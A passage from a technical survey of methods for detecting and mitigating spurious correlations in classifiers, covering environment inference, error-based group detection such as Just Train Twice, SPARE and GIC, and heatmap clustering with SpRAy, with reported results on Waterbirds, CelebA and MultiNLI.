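A land-cover experiment shows how much the choice of Z matters. Models were trained to classify land from satellite data outside Africa, then tested on data from Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate variables 62.5% and ZIN with latitude and longitude 66.1%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two ZIN results to the first condition, since climate is directly informative about land cover. In a CelebA task of recognising smiles, with gender as the spurious attribute, standard training and ZIN with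 one extra attribute as Z both had a worst-case accuracy of 47.6%. ZIN with seven extra attributes reached 67.3%, and IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%.

So Z does not have to identify the spurious feature, but someone still has to choose Z. Checking the first condition properly would require already knowing the core features. *Provably Invariant Learning Without Domain Information* (Tan et al., 2023) avoids the need for a separate Z by dividing the data according to attributes of the input that are independent of the label. This works only under further conditions on the data. For reward models, *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) gives identifiability results both with and without a surrogate for the spurious variable.

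### Environment Inference for Invariant Learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to construct useful environments from the inputs and labels alone. Their method, EIIL, assumes that a standard model relies on the spurious feature, and looks for the division of the data that exposes this most clearly:

1. Train a reference model in the standard way and freeze it.
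2. Give each example i a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to environment e, and adjust these probabilities to maximise the size of the gradient, with respect to w at w = 1, of (1/N) × Σ qᵢ(e) × loss(w × score(xᵢ), yᵢ).
3. Train a new model from scratch on the inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

The number w scales all the reference model's scores, so the gradient measures how much the loss in an environment would change if the model were more or less confident. A model that relies on the background would have a lower loss if it were more confident where the background always matches the bird, and much less confident where it never does. The objective is therefore large when one environment contains the images where the background matches the bird and the other contains the rest. Creager and colleagues prove that this division violates invariance as strongly as possible for a reference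 model that uses only the spurious feature.

On Waterbirds, most examples from the two minority groups ended up in the same inferred environment. Group DRO trained on these environments had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% for group DRO with true group labels. On Colored MNIST, IRM did slightly better with inferred environments than with the dataset's own (68.4% against 65.5%). In the original environments, colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, which is a much weaker contrast than having all matches in one environment and all mismatches in the other.

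EIIL depends heavily on its reference model. Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST, which changes how accurately shape predicts the label but leaves colour's accuracy at about 85%. With more than 20% of labels flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour did, so the reference model learned shape and EIIL failed. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

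The MCOLOR result has the same explanation. A model trained the standard way relies on colour because colour predicts the label better, and EIIL then trains the new model to ignore colour, even though it is the core feature in that dataset.

### When inferred groups are useful

Even a good reference model may lead to bad groups. In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two criteria that inferred groups must meet before invariant learning can remove a spurious feature. They assume that core and spurious features are independent once the label is known.

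- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it must have no relation to the label at all.
- **Label balance:** the classes must occur in the same proportions in every group.

A dataset with two spurious features can violate falsity exposure. Suppose a digit's colour agrees with the label 90% of the time and a patch in the corner agrees 80% of the time, independently of each other for a given label. If a standard model mostly follows colour, EIIL separates the examples where colour agrees with the label from those where it doesn't. The patch still agrees with the label 80% of the time in both groups, so it looks like a core feature.

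Label balance matters because the relation between a core feature and the label also depends on how common each class is. If one group is mostly contradictions and another mostly isn't, the same evidence justifies different predictions in the two groups, and the core feature looks unstable. A perfect split of Waterbirds into matches and mismatches gives the two groups almost exactly the same label balance, with 3.3 landbirds per waterbird in each. On MultiNLI, though, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 in one of EIIL's groups and 0.17 in the other.

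Chen, Xiong and colleagues propose SCILL, which aims to meet both criteria. It sorts examples by the reference model's output and splits them until that output barely helps predict the label within each group. It then reweights the classes so that all groups have the same class proportions. They tested it on digits with a spurious colour and a spurious patch, where a model that uses only shape would score about 75%. With settings chosen on ordinary validation data, standard training scored 50.6%, EIIL 50.6% to 51.4% and SCILL 59.8% to 62.5%, depending on the type of invariance penalty. On HANS, which tests whether models judge sentence pairs by their overlapping words, standard training scored 64.9%, EIIL 63.2% to 65.6% and SCILL 68.6% to 69.7%. Adding only the class weights to EIIL did not help.

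A user can check label balance by counting. Falsity exposure is harder to check because it covers every spurious feature, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Assuming that spurious features come first

Most papers on automatic methods acknowledge that these methods need an assumption about spurious features. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) gives simplicity bias as a representative example, where features that a network learns early or easily are assumed more likely to be spurious. *Sebra* (2025) lists others, such as the assumption that spurious attributes form clusters in a network's feature space.

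Theory gives some support to the idea that networks learn spurious features first, but only under certain conditions. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), the core feature's early contribution to a two-layer network's output is at most roughly proportional to R_s / R_c, where R is a feature's noise divided by its signal and the subscripts stand for spurious and core. The early network therefore uses almost nothing but the spurious feature when that feature is much cleaner, but the bound is not very informative when the two are about equally noisy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) similarly ties faster learning to a spurious feature that is frequent and stronger than the core one.

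*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) presents evidence that spurious features hurt generalisation only when they are easier to learn than the core features. If that always held, a detector that looks for features learned early would miss nothing important. The watermarks that Marty and colleagues studied are a counterexample, since networks with enough data also learned to use complicated cues. A network may also never reach a point where it has learned only the spurious feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes networks learning spurious and core features at once, to a degree that depends on the features' relative complexity and on the strength of the spurious correlation.

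The assumption is false when the easy feature is the right one, as colour is in MCOLOR. In that case, suppressing whatever the network learned first makes the model worse.

### Assuming that the correlation varies

Other methods assume that a spurious correlation changes from one dataset to another while the core relation stays the same. GIC, for example, compares the training data with a second dataset. Han and Zou (2024) note in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* that this comparison provides no signal if both datasets have the same group proportions.

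Environment labels do not help if the spurious features have the same relation to the label in every environment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the core features in that case. For example, if every clinic placed a ruler beside 90% of its malignant lesions, comparing clinics would not reveal that the ruler is a spurious feature.

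When the environments do differ, how much they differ matters more than how many there are. Under further assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number of core dimensions, E the number of environments and γ the size of the differences between them. Doubling γ cuts the requirement to a quarter. Doubling E halves the number per environment but leaves the total the same. The differences must also cover every direction in which spurious features can vary, and two environments can expose only one such direction.

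Finding the core features may still take too much computation. In tests with 4 core features among 20, checking all 4,845 possible sets required up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if a certain search problem is as hard as they assume, no fast algorithm can find the core feature in some cases where the data are sufficient to identify it.

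Chen, Bian and colleagues propose doing without environment labels if the spurious relation varies and the core feature is consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, than the spurious one. These assumptions rule out their own 80% example. But Lin and colleagues' two histories with 75% and 85% both meet the assumptions and still give the same pooled data, so the assumptions are not enough to tell them apart. The theorem for Chen, Bian and colleagues' method, GALA, also takes the size of the core piece as given. It further requires two subsets of the data whose spurious pieces are unrelated, which GALA tries to obtain from an ordinary model's correct and incorrect predictions.

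In the GALA paper's tests on three-class graphs, GALA scored 84.3% when the core feature was stronger (80% against 60%) and 76.4% when the spurious feature was stronger (90% against 80%). GIL, an earlier method that infers environments, fell from 83.5% in the first setting to 51.8% in the second.

The assumption also fails when the core relation itself changes between places or periods, because a method that keeps only stable features will discard it.

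### Asking what is relevant

A person or a language model can supply knowledge of what the task is about, which correlations lack. In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how little correlations show without that knowledge. They used film posters and plots labelled by genre, and two collections of videos in which actors express emotions, with annotations that mark features as core or spurious. They ranked groups of features by their mutual information with the label, which G-AUDIT calls utility. Several of the top 20 groups were mostly spurious. In one video collection, surface appearance and visual effects had more mutual information with the emotion than small facial movements did.

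They also compared how well the classes separate with only core or only spurious features. By one measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, the difference was marginal, and the spurious features sometimes did as well or better. A high utility score in an audit is therefore a reason to examine an attribute, but it doesn't show that it is spurious.

People can indicate which features are relevant while they label data. In the robot-learning experiments of *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), each preference came with a stated reason. The baseline methods improved only slightly with more preferences before levelling off, because the extra examples reinforced their reliance on spurious features. The proposed method, ReCouPLe, uses the reasons to steer the reward away from those features, and it kept improving with more data.

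Judgement fails when nobody can see or name the feature. A dermatologist would probably not notice the traces of an image's original height that networks picked up in the skin-lesion audit. Language models may also fail to keep to the distinction they are asked to make. Chung and colleagues prompted a vision-language model to predict labels from spurious cues alone, but expected it to follow the instruction imperfectly, so they also restricted its input and assumed only that its answers leaned towards those cues.

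## Flagging examples from a model's own errors

A model that used only the background would misclassify 240 Waterbirds training images, which make up the two minority groups. The errors of a model that relies on a spurious feature can therefore stand in for missing group labels. Someone could retrain with more weight on those errors without knowing that the background was the problem.

It is difficult to get a network to make those errors because standard training fits almost every training image, even in the worst group. As *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out, a model that fits its training data perfectly leaves no misclassified examples to use. Detection methods therefore stop training early, use held-out data, weaken the model or perturb its inputs.

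### Signals from early training

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, stop a first model before it can memorise the exceptions, then train a second one with extra copies of whatever the first got wrong:

```
input: training set D, number of epochs T, factor λ

first  ← standard training on D for T epochs
E      ← all examples (x, y) in D with first(x) ≠ y
D_up   ← each example in E λ times, every other example once
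second ← standard training of a new model on D_up

return second
```

Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, these gains close 75% of the gap to group DRO with true group labels. The share ranges from about half on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, where balancing the two classes does about as well as group DRO. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, most on CelebA, from 95.6% to 88.0%.

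On Waterbirds, the second model did well when T, the number of epochs the first model trained for, was between 40 and 60, and worse when T was much smaller or larger. Liu and colleagues chose T using group labels on a validation set.

The error set also contains many images whose background matches the bird. The rates that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply about 257 flagged images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water, and about 135 waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that waterbirds on water are flagged because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, but swapping every flagged image for a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. So the mix of groups in the error set matters much more than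 which images it contains, and part of the benefit comes from balancing the classes.

The signal is much weaker on MultiNLI. The first model misclassified roughly 30% of the training set, and the worst group made up only 2.2% of those errors, compared with 1.0% of the data as a whole.

SPARE uses the early network's outputs instead of counting its mistakes. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* proves that, in the first steps of training a two-layer network, a spurious feature s pushes the output towards class c by an amount roughly proportional to

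(n(c, s) − n(c′, s)) × ‖v_s‖² × t

Here n(c, s) is the number of examples of class c that have the feature s, n(c′, s) is the number in the other class, ‖v_s‖ is the strength of the feature and t is the number of training steps. For land backgrounds in Waterbirds, the difference is 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 in favour of "landbird". For water backgrounds, it is 1,057 − 184 = 873 in favour of "waterbird". The two backgrounds therefore move the outputs for waterbird images in opposite directions, and these outputs separate into two clusters.

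SPARE trains a model for an epoch or two, clusters its outputs within each class, and then samples more often from the smaller clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by checking how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, against 83.1% and 81.5% for Just Train Twice in the same comparison.

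Better flagging explains only part of that lead. Combining SPARE's clusters with the upweighting step from Just Train Twice gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% on Waterbirds, about 3 points better than with the original error set. The other 5 points came from SPARE's sampling method.

### Signals from a finished model

A finished network has few errors left on its training images, but it still makes them on new images. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, therefore set aside a fifth of the training data, train on the rest until convergence, and refit only the last layer on the held-out part. Each held-out example gets a weight proportional to

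β_y × exp(−γ × p)

where p is the probability that the finished model gave to the correct class, γ sets how strongly to favour poorly predicted examples, and β_y is one divided by the number of held-out examples in class y. With γ = 4.4, an image with p = 0.1 weighs about 50 times as much as an image of the same class with p = 0.99. A penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one, so that the refit doesn't sacrifice the majority groups.

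At that value of γ, the four Waterbirds groups received 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4% on Waterbirds, 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. The method added about 6% to standard training time, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice.

On CelebA, no value of γ balances the groups. The first model does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, but there are about 16 times as many blond women, so raising the weight of poorly predicted blond people mostly adds weight to women. To test whether a better formula would help, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the first model's predictions and the class labels into the most balanced weights possible, but it could not balance the groups either. This failure points to a limit on every method that reweights examples using only a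 model's predictions and the class labels, including Just Train Twice. With weights based on the true groups, refitting the last layer reached 86%.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses the same signal more simply. Its method, EVaLS, picks equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples and refits the last layer on them.

In selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), LaBonte and colleagues run a finished network and an early-stopped copy on held-out examples and select those where the two models' predicted probabilities differ most. They then finetune the finished network's last layer on the selected examples, with the classes balanced. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so someone has to label only the selected examples, sometimes as few as 20.

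LaBonte and colleagues also tried selecting examples by loss, by disagreement between the finished network and a version with some last-layer nodes randomly switched off (dropout), and at random. Worst-group accuracies were:

| How SELF selects examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest loss, finished model | 92.6 | 83.0 | 62.7 | 72.2 |
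| Highest loss, early-stopped model | 92.2 | 80.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| Disagreement with dropout | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.9 | 68.7 |
| Disagreement with early-stopped model | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Random selection does surprisingly well. On Waterbirds, this is probably because the held-out examples come from the validation set, whose backgrounds are already balanced. On CivilComments, random selection beats every kind of flagging. Flagging clearly helps on MultiNLI and may help on CelebA, although the CelebA results varied by several points between runs.

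CivilComments also violates an assumption behind Just Train Twice. Worst-group accuracy on this dataset falls as training goes on, so the early model relies less on the spurious feature than the finished one. Its mistakes therefore don't reliably identify minority-group examples. Disagreement between the two models can still flag useful examples, because it doesn't matter which one relies more on the spurious feature.

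### Classifiers made to follow the spurious feature

Stromberg and colleagues developed Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD) in 2024 because wrong group labels harm the methods that depend on them. RAD fits a linear classifier to the last-layer features of a trained network and deliberately weakens it with a very strong ℓ1 penalty, so it can use only a few features. When the data has a strong spurious correlation, the researchers expect most of these features to be spurious. RAD treats every example this classifier gets wrong as a minority example, then trains a second linear classifier on all the examples, with extra weight on the flagged ones.

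The type of penalty matters a lot on some datasets. When Stromberg and colleagues replaced ℓ1 with the more common ℓ2 penalty in the first classifier, worst-group accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. It hardly changed on Waterbirds (92.5% against 92.2%), but RAD also takes its examples from the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced.

GIC, which Han and Zou published in the same year, trains a classifier to predict the spurious attribute itself, without any labels for that attribute. It needs a second dataset in which the groups occur in different proportions. If y is the class and a is the classifier's guess at the attribute, GIC minimises

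H(y, a) − γ × KL( P_train(y | a) ‖ P_comparison(y | a) )

The first term is the cross-entropy between class and guess, which is small when the guess predicts the class well. The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of the class given the guess differs between the two datasets. Subtracting it favors a guess whose relation to the class changes from one dataset to the other.

The background fits this description. In the Waterbirds training set, 98% of images with land backgrounds show landbirds, compared with 78% in the validation set. For water backgrounds, the share showing waterbirds drops from 85% to 22%. A guess based on the bird would have about the same relation to the class in both datasets. Without the second term, GIC would be an ordinary classifier, and its guesses could follow the bird as easily as the background.

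If the comparison data is unlabelled, GIC uses the network's features in place of the class labels. If there is no second dataset, Han and Zou suggest making one by resampling the training set, for example by oversampling a standard model's errors. Oversampling errors depends on the errors being informative, much as Just Train Twice does.

GIC found over 80% of the minority examples on Colored MNIST, CelebA and CivilComments, and over 60% on Waterbirds. Han and Zou applied the same upweighting step to groups from different methods, to compare the groups separately from the retraining. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 87.2% with GIC's groups, 84.8% with EIIL's and 81.5% with groups based on a standard model's errors. On Waterbirds, GIC's groups did only 0.3 points better than those based on the standard model's errors (84.1% against 83.8%).

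On CelebA, 91.7% of the faces whose gender GIC got wrong were women, typically with short hair, whom it classified as men. The attribute it inferred therefore seems closer to hair length than to gender. When a method resamples the inferred groups, these errors put too many blond women in the group meant for blond men. The errors do less harm when retraining blends pairs of images that share a class but differ in the inferred attribute. With this blending, GIC reached 89.4% on CelebA, about the same as a similar method with true gender labels (89.3%). On Waterbirds it reached 86.3%, compared with 89.2% with true labels.

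### Blurring the training images

In a study from August 2026, Kumar looks for a signal in the training images after the network has fitted nearly all of them. Kumar argues that memorised answers are more fragile than those the network reaches by a shared rule, so a disturbance should change them more often.

The test blurs every training image once and flags the image if the converged network's prediction changes. The blur is 21 pixels wide, roughly a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but preserves colour and coarse structure. The test needs no cutoff score, early-stopping epoch or group labels.

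| Group | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The test flagged 462 images, including 169 of the 240 that belonged to a minority group. Its recall was therefore 70.4%, but its precision was only 36.6%.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and trained a new network, starting from the same pretrained weights, with equal sampling from the resulting four groups. Test accuracies were:

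| | Standard training | Rebalanced by blur test | Rebalanced by true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| Overall | 85.8 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, which is 82% of the improvement from using the true group labels. Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, since giving extra weight to a majority image does little damage.

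The flag rates help explain why the two minority groups gained so differently. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, so this group's share of the sampled images rose from 1.2% to about 13%. Only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, and that group's share rose from 3.8% to about 9%. With true labels, each group would have had 25%. The false positives may not harm the majority images, but they take up places in the sample that minority images could have had.

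This evidence is preliminary. Kumar used one dataset, one random seed and one blur size, and did not compare the method with other detectors under matched conditions. Early results suggest that the signal is weaker before the network has converged, but Kumar left a systematic test for later. The choice of blur may also matter, because a forest or a lake is still recognisable after blurring, while the details of a bird may not be. If the spurious feature were a small metal token in an X-ray, the blur might erase it and change the model's answers for the majority images instead.

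### Comparing the results

The worst-group accuracies below come from different set-ups, and each row gives one version of the method:

| Method | Signal | Retrains on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (2021) | Early mistakes | Training set | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| SPARE (2023) | Clusters of early outputs | Training set | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting (2023) | Loss of a finished model | Held-out fifth of training set | 90.4 | 82.0 |
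| SELF (2023) | Disagreement with early-stopped model | Part of validation set | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| RAD (2024) | Mistakes of a weakened linear model | Half of validation set | 92.5 | 83.5 |
| GIC (2024) | Predicted attribute | Training set | 86.3 | 89.4 |
| Blur test (2026) | Changed predictions | Training set | 80.8 | – |

SELF and RAD have the highest scores on Waterbirds, but both retrain on validation images with balanced backgrounds. The blur test has the lowest score, but even true group labels gave only 85.8% in Kumar's set-up. The CelebA column is more informative because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set. Most of the results come from ResNet-50, an image network from 2016, so they are weak evidence about much larger recent models.

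### When errors mark something else

Memorisation can leave a method with too few errors even if it uses held-out images instead of training images. Automatic Feature Reweighting holds out a fifth of Waterbirds, which contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. If the spurious correlation were perfect, there would be no minority examples, so reweighting could not help. Stopping training earlier produces more errors, but many are unrelated to the spurious feature. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* reports that Just Train Twice and EIIL also put many minority examples in the majority group, and then have to give the few they find a very large weight.

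Another problem is that these methods also flag mislabeled images. If a landbird on land is labeled as a waterbird, a model that relies on the background will predict "landbird", which counts as an error, just as it does for a real waterbird on land. If 1% of the labels in the two majority groups of Waterbirds were wrong, Just Train Twice would train its second model on extra copies of about 46 mislabeled images, nearly as many as the 56 real waterbirds on land.

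*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) uses this similarity to find minority examples with a measure designed for finding wrong labels. The measure is how much the loss on an example would rise if that example were removed from training. But if one measure finds both kinds of example, it can't by itself tell them apart. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) notes that simple adjustments to the loss can make an ordinary classifier robust to wrong labels, but don't help methods that first flag examples and then retrain.

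Correctly labelled examples can also be hard for reasons unrelated to the spurious feature, such as a branch hiding half of a bird. LaBonte and colleagues found that the examples with the highest loss may be too hard to be useful. On MultiNLI, the refitted last layer's accuracy on its own selected examples was as low as 0%, which suggests that the network's features were not good enough to classify them.

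The opposite can happen too, when the spurious feature has so much influence on the loss that it hides how hard the core feature is. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* proves, for a simplified model, that early in training every minority example has a higher expected loss than a random guess would, and every majority example a lower one, if

β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

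where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be just over 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. With α = 0.6, it has to be five times as strong, so early loss is a much less dependable signal when the correlation is weak.

When the condition holds, early loss reveals the minority groups but gives little information about the birds, because an unusual bird on its usual background looks like an easy example. The method proposed in that work therefore trains two models. The first is trained with more weight on the examples that are already easy for it, which strengthens its reliance on the spurious feature. The second is trained with the first model's log-probabilities added to its output, so it mainly learns what the first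 one missed. Each example then gets one difficulty score for its spurious feature and another for its core feature. A standard model trained on 10% of Waterbirds, selected with these scores, had a worst-group accuracy 11.3 points higher than standard training.

All the methods that depend on early training also fail if the network learns the spurious feature late, or at the same time as the core feature. *Complexity Matters* demonstrates this with artificial inputs made of +1s and −1s. In one version, both features are "staircases", sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which a network learns one term at a time. The network makes progress on both staircases together, so it never relies on the spurious one alone, and methods like Just Train Twice can fail completely. These methods would also miss a feature learned late, like Marty and colleagues' watermarks, because an early model's errors would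 be unrelated to it.

### Flagged examples do not name the feature

None of these methods names the spurious feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. Just Train Twice returns a set of images. About 185 of the 257 it flagged in Waterbirds show waterbirds, so someone looking through them could reasonably conclude that the model has trouble with waterbirds. This is true, but it doesn't identify the background as the cause. RAD returns only a yes or no for each example, so if a dataset had two spurious features, it would group together the examples where either one misleads the model. GIC returns an attribute value for every example, but the researchers discovered the role of hair length only by inspecting its mistakes.

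It is therefore hard to check what a method has found. Liu et al. and Kumar could calculate recall and precision because every Waterbirds image has a background label. On a new dataset, nobody would know whether the flagged examples were minority examples, wrong labels or just difficult cases. Higher accuracy after retraining would not show which they were, because balancing the classes can produce much of the same gain.

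People can sometimes work out the feature from the examples. SPARE was applied to a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes and no known spurious features. The clusters with the most confusion between classes showed that the network mistook many frogs for insects. Heatmaps of the insect images then showed that the network was relying on green leaves. This worked because green leaves are easy to see and name.

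Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, start with names instead. A vision-language model describes each training image, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives from the descriptions. Each combination of a word and a class then gets the score

tanh | ln( accuracy on images of the class with the word / accuracy on images of the class without it ) |

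If a classifier were right on 93.6% of waterbird images whose descriptions include the word "water" and 57.3% of those whose descriptions don't, the score for "water" would be 0.45. If its accuracy were the same on both groups, the score would be 0. A person who sees a high score can judge whether water should matter, although the descriptions can be wrong. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a lemon on a tree, which the vision-language model might describe as a yellow bird.

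## Finding features through explanations and internal representations

When a method only flags images, someone still has to work out what they have in common. Other methods look for the spurious feature in how the network reached its predictions, using heatmaps or the network's internal features.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow and can mislead. Delzer and Bender point out that many images don't contain the spurious feature, so their heatmaps can look reasonable even if the model relies on that feature elsewhere. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts a whole class's heatmaps into clusters:

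1. Compute a heatmap for every image. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for the class and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.
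2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Build a similarity graph. Link each heatmap hᵢ to its nearest neighbours hⱼ with weight sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. All other pairs get a weight of zero.
4. Compute the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the weights and the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's total weight. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every heatmap a short list of coordinates, and an ordinary algorithm such as k-means clusters those.
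5. Show the clusters to a person, who decides what each one represents and whether it is a legitimate way to recognise the class.

The user can also estimate the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. If the graph consisted of three unconnected pieces, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. Real clusters usually have a few links between them, so the user looks for a large jump from one eigenvalue to the next.

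Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Their classifier, an older type that isn't a neural network, recognised horses in four ways. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two relied on a photographer's source tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag, and pasting it onto a photograph of a car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

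The researchers had already noticed the tag by reading individual heatmaps, so a neural network trained on the same collection was a better test of SpRAy. Because the network accepted only square images, the software padded the borders of the others. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise them. Manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 classes had missed this, but SpRAy's clusters revealed it.

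Lapuschkin and colleagues call the method "semi-automated". People also make choices before any clusters appear. In step 2, for example, adding up the relevance within each block of pixels preserves information about where the relevance is, and Lapuschkin and colleagues note that a different choice would focus the analysis on other aspects of the heatmaps. Pixel heatmaps can't separate some features that overlap in the image, such as a colour cast and a background texture. Delzer and Bender suggest using relevance from a deeper layer in such cases, but they found that SpRAy still struggled with complex features and very small minority groups.

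Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy with a score for how clearly a class's clusters separate, so a person can inspect the most suspicious classes first. The score doesn't distinguish legitimate clusters from spurious ones, because a network that recognised horses differently from the front and from the side might also produce two clear clusters. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes packages that now automate the heatmaps and clustering.

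### When nobody knows what to look for

Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a source tag will probably notice the tag in a heatmap. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help people who don't already suspect the feature.

They planted a spurious feature (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in the images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. After training, they added the feature to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class that had the feature in training. They counted a model as normal only if less than 10% of its predictions switched for every planted feature.

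They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The results for hand X-rays with a planted tag were:

| Heatmaps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, against an ideal heatmap showing only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
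| Spurious model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |

The top row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion about the tag if the user picks images that contain it. The middle row covers the case where the user has only untagged images, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. For three of the four methods, the spurious model's heatmaps have only weak similarity to a clean model's, but a user rarely has a clean model for comparison, and no heatmap can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

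The bottom row measures false alarms. The heatmaps partly highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 for dog photographs. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

Concept activation measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user chooses. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it performed poorly on the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, they could not statistically distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones.

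Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw the predictions of a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend deploying it. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features. The median ratings for models that relied on one were:

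| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

All three kinds of explanation made people more cautious, but the median fell below the midpoint only for people who had both the warning and concept activation, which had been given the right concept to test.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious features, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. SpRAy also avoids part of the problem by using heatmaps from the whole dataset, so nobody has to guess which images contain the feature. For example, it exposed the aeroplane padding, which was unexpected. But it still depends on heatmaps that highlight the right region, and it might cluster the false alarms too.

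### Neural PCA and Spurious ImageNet

Showing the model a suspected feature on its own makes it easier to rule out a false alarm. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues included this test in their search of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the model predict the class when the class object is absent.

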